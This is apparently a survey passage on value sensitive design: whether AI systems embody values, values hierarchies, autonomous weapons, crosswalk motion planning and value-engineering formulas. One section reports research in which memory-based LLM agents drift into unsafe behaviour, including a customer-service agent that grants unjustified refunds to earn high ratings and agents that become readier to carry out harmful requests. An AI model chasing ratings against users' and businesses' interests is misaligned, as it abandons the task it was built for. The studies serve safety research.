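| Technical artefact | A seat belt | Yes, if it serves the value its designers made it for |
| Human agent | An operator who takes over by remote control | No. People hold values and can build them into things |
| Institution | A rule that operators must rest between shifts | Yes, if people made the rule for the value and following it serves the value |
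| Artificial agent | The driving software | Yes, but it can lose the value by adapting |
| Technical norm | A coded rule to give way to pedestrians | Yes, if human designers wrote it for the value and executing it serves the value |

An institution can embody a value without achieving it. The Dutch rule that drivers must keep to the right or be fined by the police embodies traffic safety because it was made to keep people safe and does so if everyone follows it. If hardly anyone followed it, the rule would still embody safety but would not make traffic safer.

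Institutions regulate people, while technical norms regulate artificial agents. A taxi's software cannot perceive a social rule, so somebody has to translate the rule into code. Designers can write technical norms in advance or let the agents learn them from their surroundings and from each other. Even a useful norm does not embody a value if it emerges among the agents, because no human designed it for that value. Designers can also make a technical norm that the software always follows, which they could hardly do with a rule for people. Human operators may break the rules and endanger passengers, but they can also improvise in situations the rules do not cover.

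Few AI systems have a single designer who plans the whole. Van de Poel therefore requires only that the parts people designed for a value make the system conducive to it. The taxi service can embody safety even if the operators care only about their pay, as long as following the rules keeps passengers safe. A team can therefore sometimes add a value to an existing system by changing one rule. He thinks research on machine ethics has concentrated too much on agents and largely neglected norms.

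### Agents that learn their values

Van de Poel uses Moor's types of ethical agent to explain which artificial agents embody values. An implicit ethical agent embodies a value if its design works. A machine that merely has good or bad effects doesn't embody a value, because nobody designed it to have those effects. The vacuum that deletes its pictures embodies privacy even though its software contains no representation of privacy, because the definition requires only a design aim and a result that follows from it.

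Whether an explicit ethical agent embodies the values it reasons with depends on where those values came from. If its designers programmed in an ethical theory, the agent will typically embody some of the theory's values. If the agent is meant to learn its values from the people around it, it embodies none at first, because its designers did not make it to serve any particular value. It may also learn bad values, as the chatbot Tay did.

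It is less clear when a learning agent starts to embody a value it has learned. Suppose a care robot becomes gentle with its patients by observing good nurses. Its designers intended it to learn from nurses, but the gentleness came from the nurses, and the same robot would have become rough if it had observed rough ones. Under van de Poel's conditions, the robot could come to embody gentleness if its designers reviewed what it had learned and deliberately built on it, which would count as redesign.

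### How an agent disembodies a value

Adaptation can also remove a value that designers put in. Van de Poel defines a system as disembodying a value if it originally embodied the value but then adapts itself so that it is no longer conducive to that value under normal circumstances. This was mostly a theoretical possibility when he introduced the idea, but researchers have since observed something very similar in agents built on language models.

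Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. It ran on the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and kept a memory of what it had done and how customers had rated it. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests and recorded how often it acted unsafely, which included acting against the interests of the business. To apply van de Poel's terms, suppose that its designers had built it to be fair, by giving refunds only to customers who were entitled to them. The value would then disappear as follows:

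1. At the start, the agent refuses unjustified refunds because its designers built it to, so it embodies fairness.
2. After each conversation, it stores its action and the customer's rating. When a new request arrives, it looks up similar cases and uses them to decide what to do. For the first fifty rounds, it stays about as safe as it was.
3. Between rounds 50 and 60, a customer makes an unreasonable request. The agent grants the refund and receives a high rating.
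4. The agent now has a memory that links refunds with high ratings, and it starts to treat refunds as a way to get them.
5. At round 60, its safety collapses. It is no longer conducive to fairness in ordinary conversations, so it has disembodied the value.

Nobody reprogrammed or hacked the agent, and its language model stayed the same. Its designers' intentions did not change either, so intentions alone cannot show that a system still embodies a value.

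Ten requests in one simulated setting illustrate the process but give little evidence of how common it is. In a broader test, Shao and colleagues wrote memories for forty cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, did what had earned good ratings even though it went against the interests of users or others. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers chose memories likely to cause this behavior, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But without any memories, none of the models acted unsafely.

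Agents can become less safe even without a tempting reward. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect memories from only harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated homes, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23% on one of the web tests. The memories were all about completing tasks, so they seem to have made the agents more willing to act when they should have refused. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of harmful web requests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with memories.

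Some of this increase is not disembodiment, though. In the household test, between 18% and 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memories taught the agent to format its output correctly. Before that, the agent could not complete the harmful task. Like the privacy of the vacuum with the blurry lens, its earlier safety was unintended, so in those cases the agent had no embodied value to lose.

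Experience can also make good behaviour harder to undo. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of agents that multiply or die out according to how they act, and that learn from experience how to resolve conflicts between goals. Changing the rewards can change what they have learned, but this becomes harder as they accumulate experience. In the model, agents can also commit violations long before their general disposition changes. Because van de Poel's definition concerns what a system does under normal circumstances, an agent could seriously violate a value once and still count as embodying it.

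### The objection to "embedding"

Some critics think the idea of putting values into machines is a mistake. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue that code cannot contain values because code is physical and values are social. Programmers can let 0 stand for "male" and 1 for "female", but the digits mean this only because people agree that they do.

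Johnson and Verdicchio's first example is an ad for jobs in science and engineering that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it on a social network. The network's software auctioned each chance to show an ad, and young women cost more to reach because companies selling consumer products wanted their attention. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the code together with the advertisers' budgets and society's ideas about women and shopping, so rewriting the code might not remove it.

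Van de Poel can accept most of this, because he also treats people and social rules as parts of the system. He would disagree about what makes the system biased. Johnson and Verdicchio define values as what people consider important and hold that people attribute them to technology. For van de Poel, people can be wrong about what is valuable, so the system could be unfair even if everyone were content with it.

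Johnson and Verdicchio's example of Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, is more difficult for him. In it, the designers intend the system to protect Israeli lives, and it stops every missile until Hamas finds a tactic that gets past it and people die. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has been "disembedded" and, if so, by whom, since the designers and the code have not changed.

By van de Poel's definition, the system has not disembodied the value, because it did not adapt itself. The realised value has changed, as it would if a freak storm flooded the land behind a good dike. But if the new tactic becomes routine, the system no longer protects people under normal circumstances. It would then have lost an embodied value without changing, just as a dike would if the sea rose permanently above it. Embodied values therefore depend on a system's surroundings as well as its construction,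 and Johnson and Verdicchio are right that "embedding" wrongly suggests a fixed thing inside the machine. Still, a higher dike protects people from more floods, and engineers can work that out before a flood happens.

Johnson and Verdicchio prefer the idea of co-production, in which technology and society produce each other. Racism in society shaped what Tay wrote, and Tay in turn gave people a new idea of what racism could be. Van de Poel has moved towards this view. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) draws on the philosopher John Dewey to describe values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and revise when they no longer work well. Van de Poel's summary of the same title (2022) gives several examples. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, made people think about privacy in physical spaces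 as well as privacy of information. Embarrassing old photographs online led to a lasting demand for a right to be forgotten. Opaque machine learning made explainability a value in its own right.

If values can change, an agent can begin to fall short of a value even when neither the agent nor its surroundings have changed. The vacuum that deletes its pictures might still keep a map of every room. If people come to regard the layout of their homes as private, the robot will no longer protect privacy as they understand it, although it still works as designed.

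## From values to norms to design requirements

VSD's three investigations include no set procedure for turning a value into requirements, so a team that wants its robot vacuum to keep floor plans private must work out for itself what its engineers should build. In *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) count this gap among the method's main pitfalls. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a systematic review that found only two studies on turning abstract values into concrete requirements.

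### The three levels of a values hierarchy

In 2013 van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy to fill the gap. Values are at the top and are the most general descriptions of what is desirable. Norms, below them, state what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular context. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough for engineers to build and test. For the robot vacuum, the value might be privacy, and the norm might be that nobody outside the household should learn the layout of the home. The requirements might then be that the robot store its map only on board and erase it when the owner resells the machine.

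Van de Poel's original example was housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and the norms include providing enough living space and laying nests. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) gives two requirements for living space: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

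Two relations connect values, norms and design requirements. The first is specification, in which designers translate values into more concrete norms, and norms into more concrete requirements, adding content at each step. The second is that each requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value. For example, a farmer provides 450 cm² of floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of animal welfare. This second relation runs only one way, because nobody promotes animal welfare for the sake of floor area. Justification can run both ways, since part of the reason for treating animal welfare as a value may be that hens ought to have room to live.

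A team can therefore start from either values or design requirements. Engineers who inherit an old vacuum with a rubber bumper can ask what the bumper is for, and they may find that the original designers meant it to protect furniture rather than children. Working backward like this can recover values that nobody wrote down.

Van de Poel distinguishes specification from conceptualisation, which means clarifying what a value is and is largely independent of context. For example, setting a cage height to protect animal welfare requires knowledge of hens that analysing the concept of animal welfare does not.

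### When a specification is adequate

A norm must be an appropriate response to the value it is based on, and following it must be a sufficient response. A norm that henhouses should look attractive from the road would fail the first criterion because it does nothing for the hens' welfare. A norm about living space would fail the second on its own, because a hen with plenty of room but no nest would still lack something important to its welfare.

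A design requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what goal it sets and what actions will achieve that goal. The figure of 450 cm² meets these criteria, but so would 400 or 600. The criteria rule out irrelevant and incomplete specifications but usually leave several candidates.

Specifying a design requirement therefore takes more than deduction from a value or norm. To get from "hens should have enough living space" to "450 cm² per hen", a designer also needs the premise that 450 cm² is enough. That premise depends on biology and on a judgement about how much discomfort is acceptable.

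Two competent designers who both care about animal welfare can also disagree earlier, about what welfare is. One may follow ethologists, scientists who study animal behaviour, and define it as the fulfilment of needs that hens have in natural circumstances. This designer will want nests. Another may define welfare by how hens feel, measure it by stress, and accept a cage without a nest if stress stays low. The second designer can ask why natural circumstances should set the standard, and the first can ask whether low stress is enough for a hen to thrive.

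Designers also use this freedom to resolve conflicts between values. Van de Poel lists "respecification" among the ways to do so. If two requirements clash, the team looks for another adequate specification of one of the values, which is possible only because a value can have more than one correct set of requirements. Safety requirements also depend on materials, so they differ between a plastic ship and a steel one.

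### One value, two incompatible hierarchies

The choice of specification can determine whether anyone may build a product at all. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, show this with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They start from the value of responsibility, meaning that someone should be answerable when a weapon does wrongful harm. They derive from it the norm that a person must be in control of the outcome. They then compare two philosophers' definitions of control.

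Robert Sparrow holds that a person controls an outcome only if they can, or could, directly influence it as a cause. An autonomous weapon by its nature excludes such influence, so no design can satisfy the norm of human control, and a designer who accepts this definition must refuse the project. Johannes Himmelreich requires instead that the outcome track the person's decisions. The person must be able to give an order that would bring about the outcome in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome must not occur if they don't give it. A commander could meet this condition without touching the weapon after launch, so a designer who accepts Himmelreich's definition can work on making the weapon follow orders reliably.

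The value of responsibility does not contain either definition, so each designer had to add one before deducing anything from it. Applying Himmelreich's condition at a later step also takes judgement, because the condition refers to relevantly similar situations, and someone must decide whether a battlefield with jammed radio is relevantly similar to a test range.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven suggest choosing between definitions by asking what a concept is for. Designers identify its present function, ask whether it should have that function, and then keep, borrow or invent the definition that serves it best. The function of "control" here would be to identify people who can appropriately be held responsible. This gives the two sides a common question, though Sparrow and Himmelreich could agree on the function and still disagree about whom to blame.

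### "Counts as" rules

In *Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) adapts the hierarchy for autonomous systems. In her version, the upward links are rules stating which goal counts as a norm, and which norm counts as a value, in a given context. The form of these rules comes from the philosopher John Searle, who described social institutions with rules such as "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, a printed piece of paper counts as money in a particular country.

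Unlike "for the sake of", which gives a designer's reason, "counts as" gives a rule that a program can apply. In a family home, storing the vacuum's map on board might count as protecting privacy, while in a holiday flat the robot might also have to erase the map between guests. Designers who use such rules have to specify the context, and the robot needs some way to tell which context it is in.

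*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea for checking systems whose inner workings an inspector cannot see. They note that logicians have already formalised "counts as". They restrict the lowest level of the hierarchy to a system's inputs and outputs. In their example, a program decides on mortgages. From the customer's point of view, revealing only what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting privacy, so the program must receive no other personal data. An inspector can check this without understanding how the program reaches its decisions.

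Fairness needs more rules. One possible norm is that similar customers should get the same decision, where "similar" means in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart and loans no more than $5,000 apart. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that the choice of income measure can introduce bias, since comparing expected income over ten years instead of one favours people with permanent jobs. They also imagine a couple who are expecting a baby and plan to work part-time, which would cut their income by a quarter. Fairness to the bank might require the couple to disclose this, but the privacy rule lets them withhold it. They offer the privacy rule as a compromise and accept that others may dispute it.

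A "counts as" rule stipulates that following a norm is enough to respect the value, which is what the sufficiency criterion is supposed to test. A checking program can therefore detect that the bank broke the rule, but not that the rule was a poor interpretation of privacy. The rule's formal clarity makes this limitation easy to miss. Van de Poel acknowledges a similar problem for design for values in general, which still lacks good methods for validating that a design embeds the values its makers intended.

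### A tree that a robot uses

Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, put a robot's goals at the bottom of the hierarchy and let the robot use the result when it acts. Their imaginary robot, Robin, looks after an elderly man called Abe, whose son Bob is the main caregiver. The tree contains three values: freedom of choice, health and security. Designers can rank them in different ways:

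- A "friendly" Robin puts freedom of choice first, then health, then security.
- A "healthy" Robin puts health first, then security, then freedom of choice.
- A "servant" Robin, which obeys the caregiver, puts security first, then health, then freedom of choice.

Robin consults the ranking only when values conflict. If Abe wants a pizza that would break his diet, the friendly Robin orders it and the healthy one does not. Both turn on the television when he asks, because nothing conflicts with the request.

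The tree does not determine which Robin to build. Abe, Bob and the doctor who wrote the care plan might each choose a different one. Dignum and colleagues recommend that stakeholders deliberate about values, but warn that participation can make a result socially accepted without making it morally acceptable.

### A hierarchy for an autonomous weapon

Ilse Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, carried out a small VSD exercise on autonomous weapons for a student essay competition. Her direct stakeholders were the armed forces, the defence department and the government. Her indirect stakeholders included residents of conflict areas, the general public, engineers, campaign groups and the United Nations.

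She wrote a scenario to find their values. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp in Turkey, near the Syrian border, with an armed autonomous drone overhead. The drone detects a vehicle that will reach the convoy in less than a minute. It identifies the driver as a known insurgent and sees four people with large objects shaped like weapons. It attacks, and all four die. Some local people might later say that the passengers were only driving by.

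Verdiesen inferred that soldiers would care about security, politicians about security and responsibility, and residents about accountability and human life. She chose accountability for her hierarchy and derived two norms and five requirements from it.

| Norm | Design requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of decision-making | Display the weapon's decision tree | Users can trace how it reached a decision |
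| Transparency of decision-making | Show the variables it used, such as expected collateral damage in different attack scenarios | People can judge whether the attack was proportionate |
| Transparency of decision-making | Present sensor information, such as images of the site | People can judge whether it told fighters from civilians |
| Insight into the algorithm | Show the algorithm on a screen in readable form | Users can understand how it works |
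| Insight into the algorithm | Allow downloads of the changes it made by learning | An independent body, such as a UN war tribunal, can study them |

Several steps in this hierarchy rest on contestable judgements, starting with the choice of value. Verdiesen chose accountability because it concerns the justification of actions, it appears most often in the research literature, and it fits principles she had already adopted. A resident whose brother died in the car might put human life first and derive a requirement that a person approve every attack, or that nobody build the weapon.

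She also inferred the stakeholders' values herself, and says she did not run the experiment needed for valid results. Even with real participants, the scenario could influence the answers. A car speeding out from behind a mountain may remind soldiers who have served abroad of real danger, while most Dutch civilians would find the situation remote.

Deriving transparency from accountability is appropriate but probably not sufficient. Aler Tubella and colleagues state that transparency does not imply accountability. A tribunal could learn exactly why the drone fired and still find nobody who had to answer for it. Verdiesen can reply that she uses accountability to mean the justification of actions, which does depend on information. But Dignum, whose principles she uses, also associates accountability with blame and liability. The two meanings call for different norms, but the top of the hierarchy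 uses one word for both.

The requirements involve further judgements. A drone that relies on a neural network may have no decision tree to display, so engineers would have to decide what simplified account to show instead. Figures for collateral damage help people judge proportionality, but someone must still decide how much damage is excessive. The images would show the weapon-shaped objects the drone detected, but would not establish whether they were weapons.

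In *Design for values and the definition, specification, and operationalization of values*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) doubt that values can be measured objectively, because choosing how to measure a value also takes a value judgement. They advise designers to rely on a network of other considerations, including definitions from philosophy or law, technical standards and earlier design experience. However, standards can lag behind technology, and designers still have to interpret them.

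### What secrecy does to stakeholder involvement

Most stakeholders in an autonomous weapon will never see its requirements, because the armed forces and their suppliers classify them. Designers can still consult outsiders about hypothetical weapons, or hold separate meetings so that classified information does not pass between groups. Researchers have also convened panels of experts from the armed forces, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry. These panels did not include lay people, and some campaigners and officers may avoid such meetings because they fear how their own side will react.

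Secrecy does the most damage at the lower levels of the hierarchy. Almost everyone can agree that a weapon should be accountable and spare civilians. People are more likely to disagree about how certain the drone must be before it treats an object as a weapon, since a lower threshold protects the convoy but endangers passers-by. If that threshold is secret, outsiders can discuss only the values and some of the norms. They also cannot come back to check whether a prototype does what they meant, so the team loses the iteration that VSD relies on.

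Even in open projects, specialists usually translate values into design requirements. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) describes VSD as relying on expert opinion: technical experts turn values into norms, and existing laws and standards shape the requirements. It adds that some values may never become design characteristics. A community near a reactor could therefore state its values and later find that one of them was left out of the hierarchy.

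### Whether the hierarchy opens value judgements to debate

Supporters of the values hierarchy argue mainly that it makes value judgements explicit, so that people can challenge them. In the mortgage example, if the bank states that it defines "similar" customers as those with similar expected incomes over ten years, a temporary worker can point to the rule that puts her at a disadvantage. She could hardly do so if the bank said only that its program was fair.

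The hierarchy can also help people locate a disagreement. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, van de Poel suggested in a lecture that stakeholders who produce different hierarchies can compare them to see whether they differ over the meaning of a value, a norm, a requirement or a trade-off. An owner and a guest who quarrel about the vacuum may discover that they both want privacy, but the owner means controlling the data and the guest means collecting no data.

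A diagram can also hide judgements, because readers can question only what it shows. The Delft Design for Values Institute objects that the usual diagram omits the choice between conceptions of a value, and proposes a fourth level for it. This would help with the owner and the guest, but less with the two definitions of control, which belong to a norm. Designers would therefore need to record which definition they chose wherever a disputed concept appears.

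The hierarchy also does not cover whether to build something in the first place. A listener at the same lecture asked whether someone who cared about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said that his approach did not cover it. A carefully specified cage could therefore look like the result of taking animal welfare seriously, even to readers who would have opposed building it.

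A hierarchy with a single value at the top also omits conflicts between values. Verdiesen's readable algorithm would help a tribunal, but also an enemy who captured the drone, and her diagram leaves out security. Dignum and colleagues admit that their tree is extremely simplified, since most norms promote some values and harm others. Adding every such link would make the tree more accurate but much harder to read.

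Some conflicts between values appear only during construction. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) found that tensions between values became visible when designers worked with concrete materials and technical constraints. A team that completes its hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements before building a prototype will miss these tensions.

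People may also trust an orderly structure more than they should. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises this worry about a different method, which adds an explicit model of probabilities to a language model so that people can audit its reasoning. Officials may give the resulting record more authority than the language model's answer alone, so a mistake in the structure can do more harm. The paper also says that people can examine and correct an explicit structure in ways they cannot with an opaque model.

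On balance, the claim for the method holds for the judgements that designers write down, provided that the people affected can read them and have some power to object. For judgements they leave unwritten, drawing a second hierarchy may be more useful than adding detail to the first. Someone who saw only Sparrow's version of the weapon might take his definition of control for granted, but would notice the choice on seeing Himmelreich's version beside it. A company that has already settled its requirements has little reason to draw the rival version, so a regulator or the stakeholders themselves may have to do it.

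## Values as quantities a machine can compute

A values hierarchy ends with requirements in words, such as "the car must drive slowly near a crosswalk it cannot fully see". Before a computer can act on them, an engineer has to replace the vague words with measurable quantities and choose a mathematical form. A rule permits or forbids an action, such as driving faster than 20 km/h when a parked vehicle blocks the view. A cost function puts a number on each outcome, and the car takes the action with the lowest expected total cost. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse, sometimes with a number for how much better.

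Public debate about self-driving cars has often centred on the trolley problem, the question of whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that many other design choices matter far more morally, and that this becomes clear once people understand the mathematics behind the cars. For example, cars encounter half-hidden crosswalks every day, and somebody has to set the numbers that determine how they behave there.

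### A crosswalk behind a parked vehicle

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, applied a modified form of VSD to this problem. They started from three values that human drivers balance and that the public will probably use to judge self-driving cars: safety, legality and mobility. They then modeled the approach to the crosswalk mathematically, computed a policy for controlling the car's acceleration, and ran it in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. The numbers below come from a companion study, Thornton's *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), which used only simulation.

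The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a decision process, the car repeatedly chooses an action, and each action changes its situation and may earn a reward or a penalty. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. The process is partially observable because the car cannot see everything that matters, in this case whether someone is on the crosswalk, so it works with probabilities.

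| Part of the model | Thornton's choice |
|---|---|
| State | The car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing |
| Actions | Drive at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the desired speed |
| Observations | How much of the road ahead the laser scanner cannot see, and whether a detector reports a pedestrian |
| Rewards and penalties | +100 for finishing the path, −50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, −5 for exceeding 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) when the car cannot see a pedestrian crossing |

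The car stores a probability for every possible state, called its belief. It starts by treating all states as equally likely, so it gives a pedestrian a 50% chance of being present. After each observation it updates these probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The model encodes values as rewards and penalties. The reward for finishing represents mobility, and the penalty for driving fast without a clear view represents safety. The penalty for failing to yield represents both legality and safety, because the law requires a car to yield and failing to do so may hurt someone. The weight given to safety alone therefore can't be calculated from these three numbers.

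### What the simulations found

Thornton compared the POMDP car with an ideal car that always knew where the pedestrian was, and with a simple baseline car that set its speed by how much of the road it could not see. The ideal car yielded whether or not the parked vehicle hid the pedestrian. The baseline car also stopped correctly when the pedestrian was visible. When the pedestrian was hidden, it slowed to pass the parked vehicle, then returned to full speed and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

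The POMDP car made the opposite mistake. With the pedestrian hidden, it slowed to about 2 m/s, a fast walking pace. The steering software planned less far ahead at low speeds, so it could no longer find a way around the parked vehicle, and the car got stuck behind it. With the pedestrian in view, the car barely got past the vehicle before stopping at the crosswalk.

Thornton concluded that the model of what the sensors would detect needed improvement. In the version tested, an observation gave only weak evidence about whether anyone was crossing, which probably kept the car's estimate too close to its starting 50%. The solution method may have added to the problem, because it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step and so assigns no value to moving to where the car can see better. Thornton considered this acceptable because the car's actions were not meant to gather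 information, but a human driver edges around a parked truck partly to see past it.

The project continued in Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018). Thornton went through two rounds of VSD on the crosswalk and tested the speed controllers from both on the closed course.

### How the weights decide what the car does

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the car has only two options. If it keeps its speed, it will hit anyone on the crosswalk. If it slows down, it can always stop in time, but it loses four seconds. The car should slow down if

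*p* × *C* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that a pedestrian is there, *C* is the cost of a collision and *D* is the cost of the delay. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Chance of a pedestrian | Cost of a collision | Cost of the delay | Expected cost of keeping speed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | Slows down |
| 2% | 200 | 5 | 4 | Keeps its speed |
| 2% | 1,000 | 25 | 20 | Keeps its speed |
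| 0.4% | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | Keeps its speed |

The first three cars have the same information about the same road. They behave differently only because their designers disagreed about how bad a collision or a delay is.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. With a delay cost of 5 and a collision cost of 1,000, the car slows down whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 0.5%. This makes hitting someone only as bad as 200 four-second delays, or about 13 minutes of waiting. Hardly anyone would defend that openly, though the 0.5% threshold may sound cautious. If the designers instead made a collision as bad as ten million delays, the car would slow down whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeded one in ten million, so it would slow at every hidden crosswalk. A car with more speeds to choose from might keep slowing until it got stuck, as Thornton's did.

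Designers also have to decide which values to express as costs and which as rules. In the thesis, Thornton compares rules to deontology and costs to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right. Thornton also draws on virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help weigh staying on the planned path against avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. In one experiment, an obstruction blocked the car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. A car that treats the line as an absolute rule has to wait behind the obstruction, while a car that treats it as a cost can cross once waiting has a higher cost than crossing. A care robot that drives around patients needs similar weights.

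### Alignment as an average change

A city considering a new traffic rule might want to know how well the rule serves a value across everyone who follows it. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) offers a formula for this. It describes the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. For a given person and value *v*, Prf*ᵥ*(*s*, *s′*) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the person prefers the later state *s′* to the earlier state *s* with respect to that value, with a positive number meaning an improvement.

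A norm changes which steps are possible or where they lead. A 20% income tax, for example, changes how much money a worker has after payday. A path is a sequence of steps in which each begins where the last one ended. The alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v* is then

Algn(*n*, *v*) = Σ Prf*ᵥ*(*s*, *s′*) / *L*,

where the sum covers every step of every path that is possible under the norm, and *L* is the total number of steps in those paths. In words, alignment is the average change per step.

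This example uses invented preferences and a world with three states: a car is approaching a crosswalk that someone is using, the car has waited, or the car has driven straight through.

| Step | Safety | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| From approaching to having waited | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| From approaching to having driven through | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Without a norm, both paths are possible. Alignment with safety is (0.6 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.1, and alignment with mobility is (−0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.2. A norm that cars must wait removes the second path, so alignment with safety rises to 0.6 and alignment with mobility falls to −0.4.

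To judge the norm overall, someone has to combine the two values. A plain average gives 0.1 with the norm and 0.05 without it, a slight advantage for the norm. If mobility counts twice as much as safety, the weighted average is about −0.07 with the norm and 0.1 without it, so it is better not to have the norm. Sierra and colleagues mention the plain average as one option but leave the choice open.

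The formula also counts every path equally, however rarely anyone takes it. If 95% of drivers would have waited anyway, an average weighted by frequency would put alignment with safety at 0.53 without the norm, and the norm would add only 0.07 instead of 0.7. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using probabilities when they are known.

They tested the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They compared three norms: no tax, a tax of one third on all winnings, and a graduated tax that took more from larger winnings. For each norm they sampled 20,000 ten-round games. One definition of equality used the gap between the players' totals as a share of the richer player's total. By that definition, the graduated tax was best aligned with equality whenever one player always made the same move. The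 flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrank both totals by the same proportion.

They also tried three other preference functions under the label "equality". One of them preferred states in which the player had more, whatever the other player had, and under it having no tax was always best or tied for best. This function has nothing to do with equality, but the formula works with it just as well. Montes and Sierra (2020) later built on the same model, adding ideas from game theory, hoping to prove that a system complies with people's values.

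### Value engineering

Several of these researchers work at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, where the wider programme is called value engineering. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza divide it into choosing values, embedding them in a system, and assessing the result. Their example is a city's policy on water use. A city that chooses sustainability can interpret it as a target for average water use per person and pursue that target with subsidies for water-saving devices. A function scores each state of the simulated city by how close it comes to the target. The city can also compare the costs of different policies and check whether each group of stakeholders would accept them. Some simulated households may not care about sustainability.

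Montes, Osman and colleagues make a more radical proposal in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper from 2023. In VSD, as they describe it, a human designer writes the norms that govern a group of agents. They would have the designer write only the goals that give each value its meaning and let the agents negotiate the norms. If the agents were self-driving cars, this might work as follows:

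1. One car proposes a norm, such as a lower speed limit beside parked vehicles.
2. Each car models how all of them would behave under the norm, treating it as a game, and predicts the outcome.
3. It scores the outcome on each of its goals, using a scale that runs from complete neglect of a value to perfect compliance.
4. It compares the scores with its own priorities and supports or opposes the norm.

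The goals are permanent, so a car does not stop pursuing safety after one safe trip. The main advantage is that if people change the goals or their order of importance, the agents can work out new norms without a redesign. But agents with very different priorities may never agree, and the result depends on how much power each has in the negotiation. The designers would still have to choose the bargaining rules, which affect whose values prevail.

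The proposal also conflicts with van de Poel's view that a norm which emerges among artificial agents does not embody a value, because no human designed it. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* argues that such norms do embody values, because the agents select them for serving those values. This seems right where people designed the goals to serve a value and the agents select norms that serve it, because people have then delegated a design task and their intention still explains the result.

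### Newer formal models

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) sets out a model, which they revised in February 2026, that resembles a values hierarchy with numbers attached. The lowest level contains properties that a program can check. Each item has an importance from −1 to 1, and above the lowest level this is the average importance of the items directly below it.

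Osman and d'Inverno's main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered any. A community that supported older people rejected this definition, since its older members would mostly ask for help. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno let each community keep its own definition by setting the importance of unwanted properties to zero.

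The researchers calculate alignment by multiplying each property's importance by how well the community satisfies it, adding the results and dividing by the number of properties. For two properties with importances of 1 and 0.5 and satisfaction of 0.5 and 0.9, alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. They are also working with doctors at a Barcelona hospital to model the four principles of medical ethics in this way.

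Other researchers want to infer the numbers from what people choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) models alignment with each value as a ranking that allows ties, then uses a function to combine the rankings. People therefore don't have to specify by hand how important each value is. The Barcelona position paper urges caution about learning values from examples, because an example of good behaviour does not reveal the goal behind it and a single action can serve one value while neglecting another.

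Some researchers have recently objected to treating values as preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a preference captures the result of someone's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Suppose two residents both want cars to slow down on their street, one to protect children and the other to reduce noise. Their recorded preferences would be the same, but quiet electric cars would satisfy only the second resident. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are not basic enough to be the target of alignment, and proposes aligning systems with norms suited to their roles instead.

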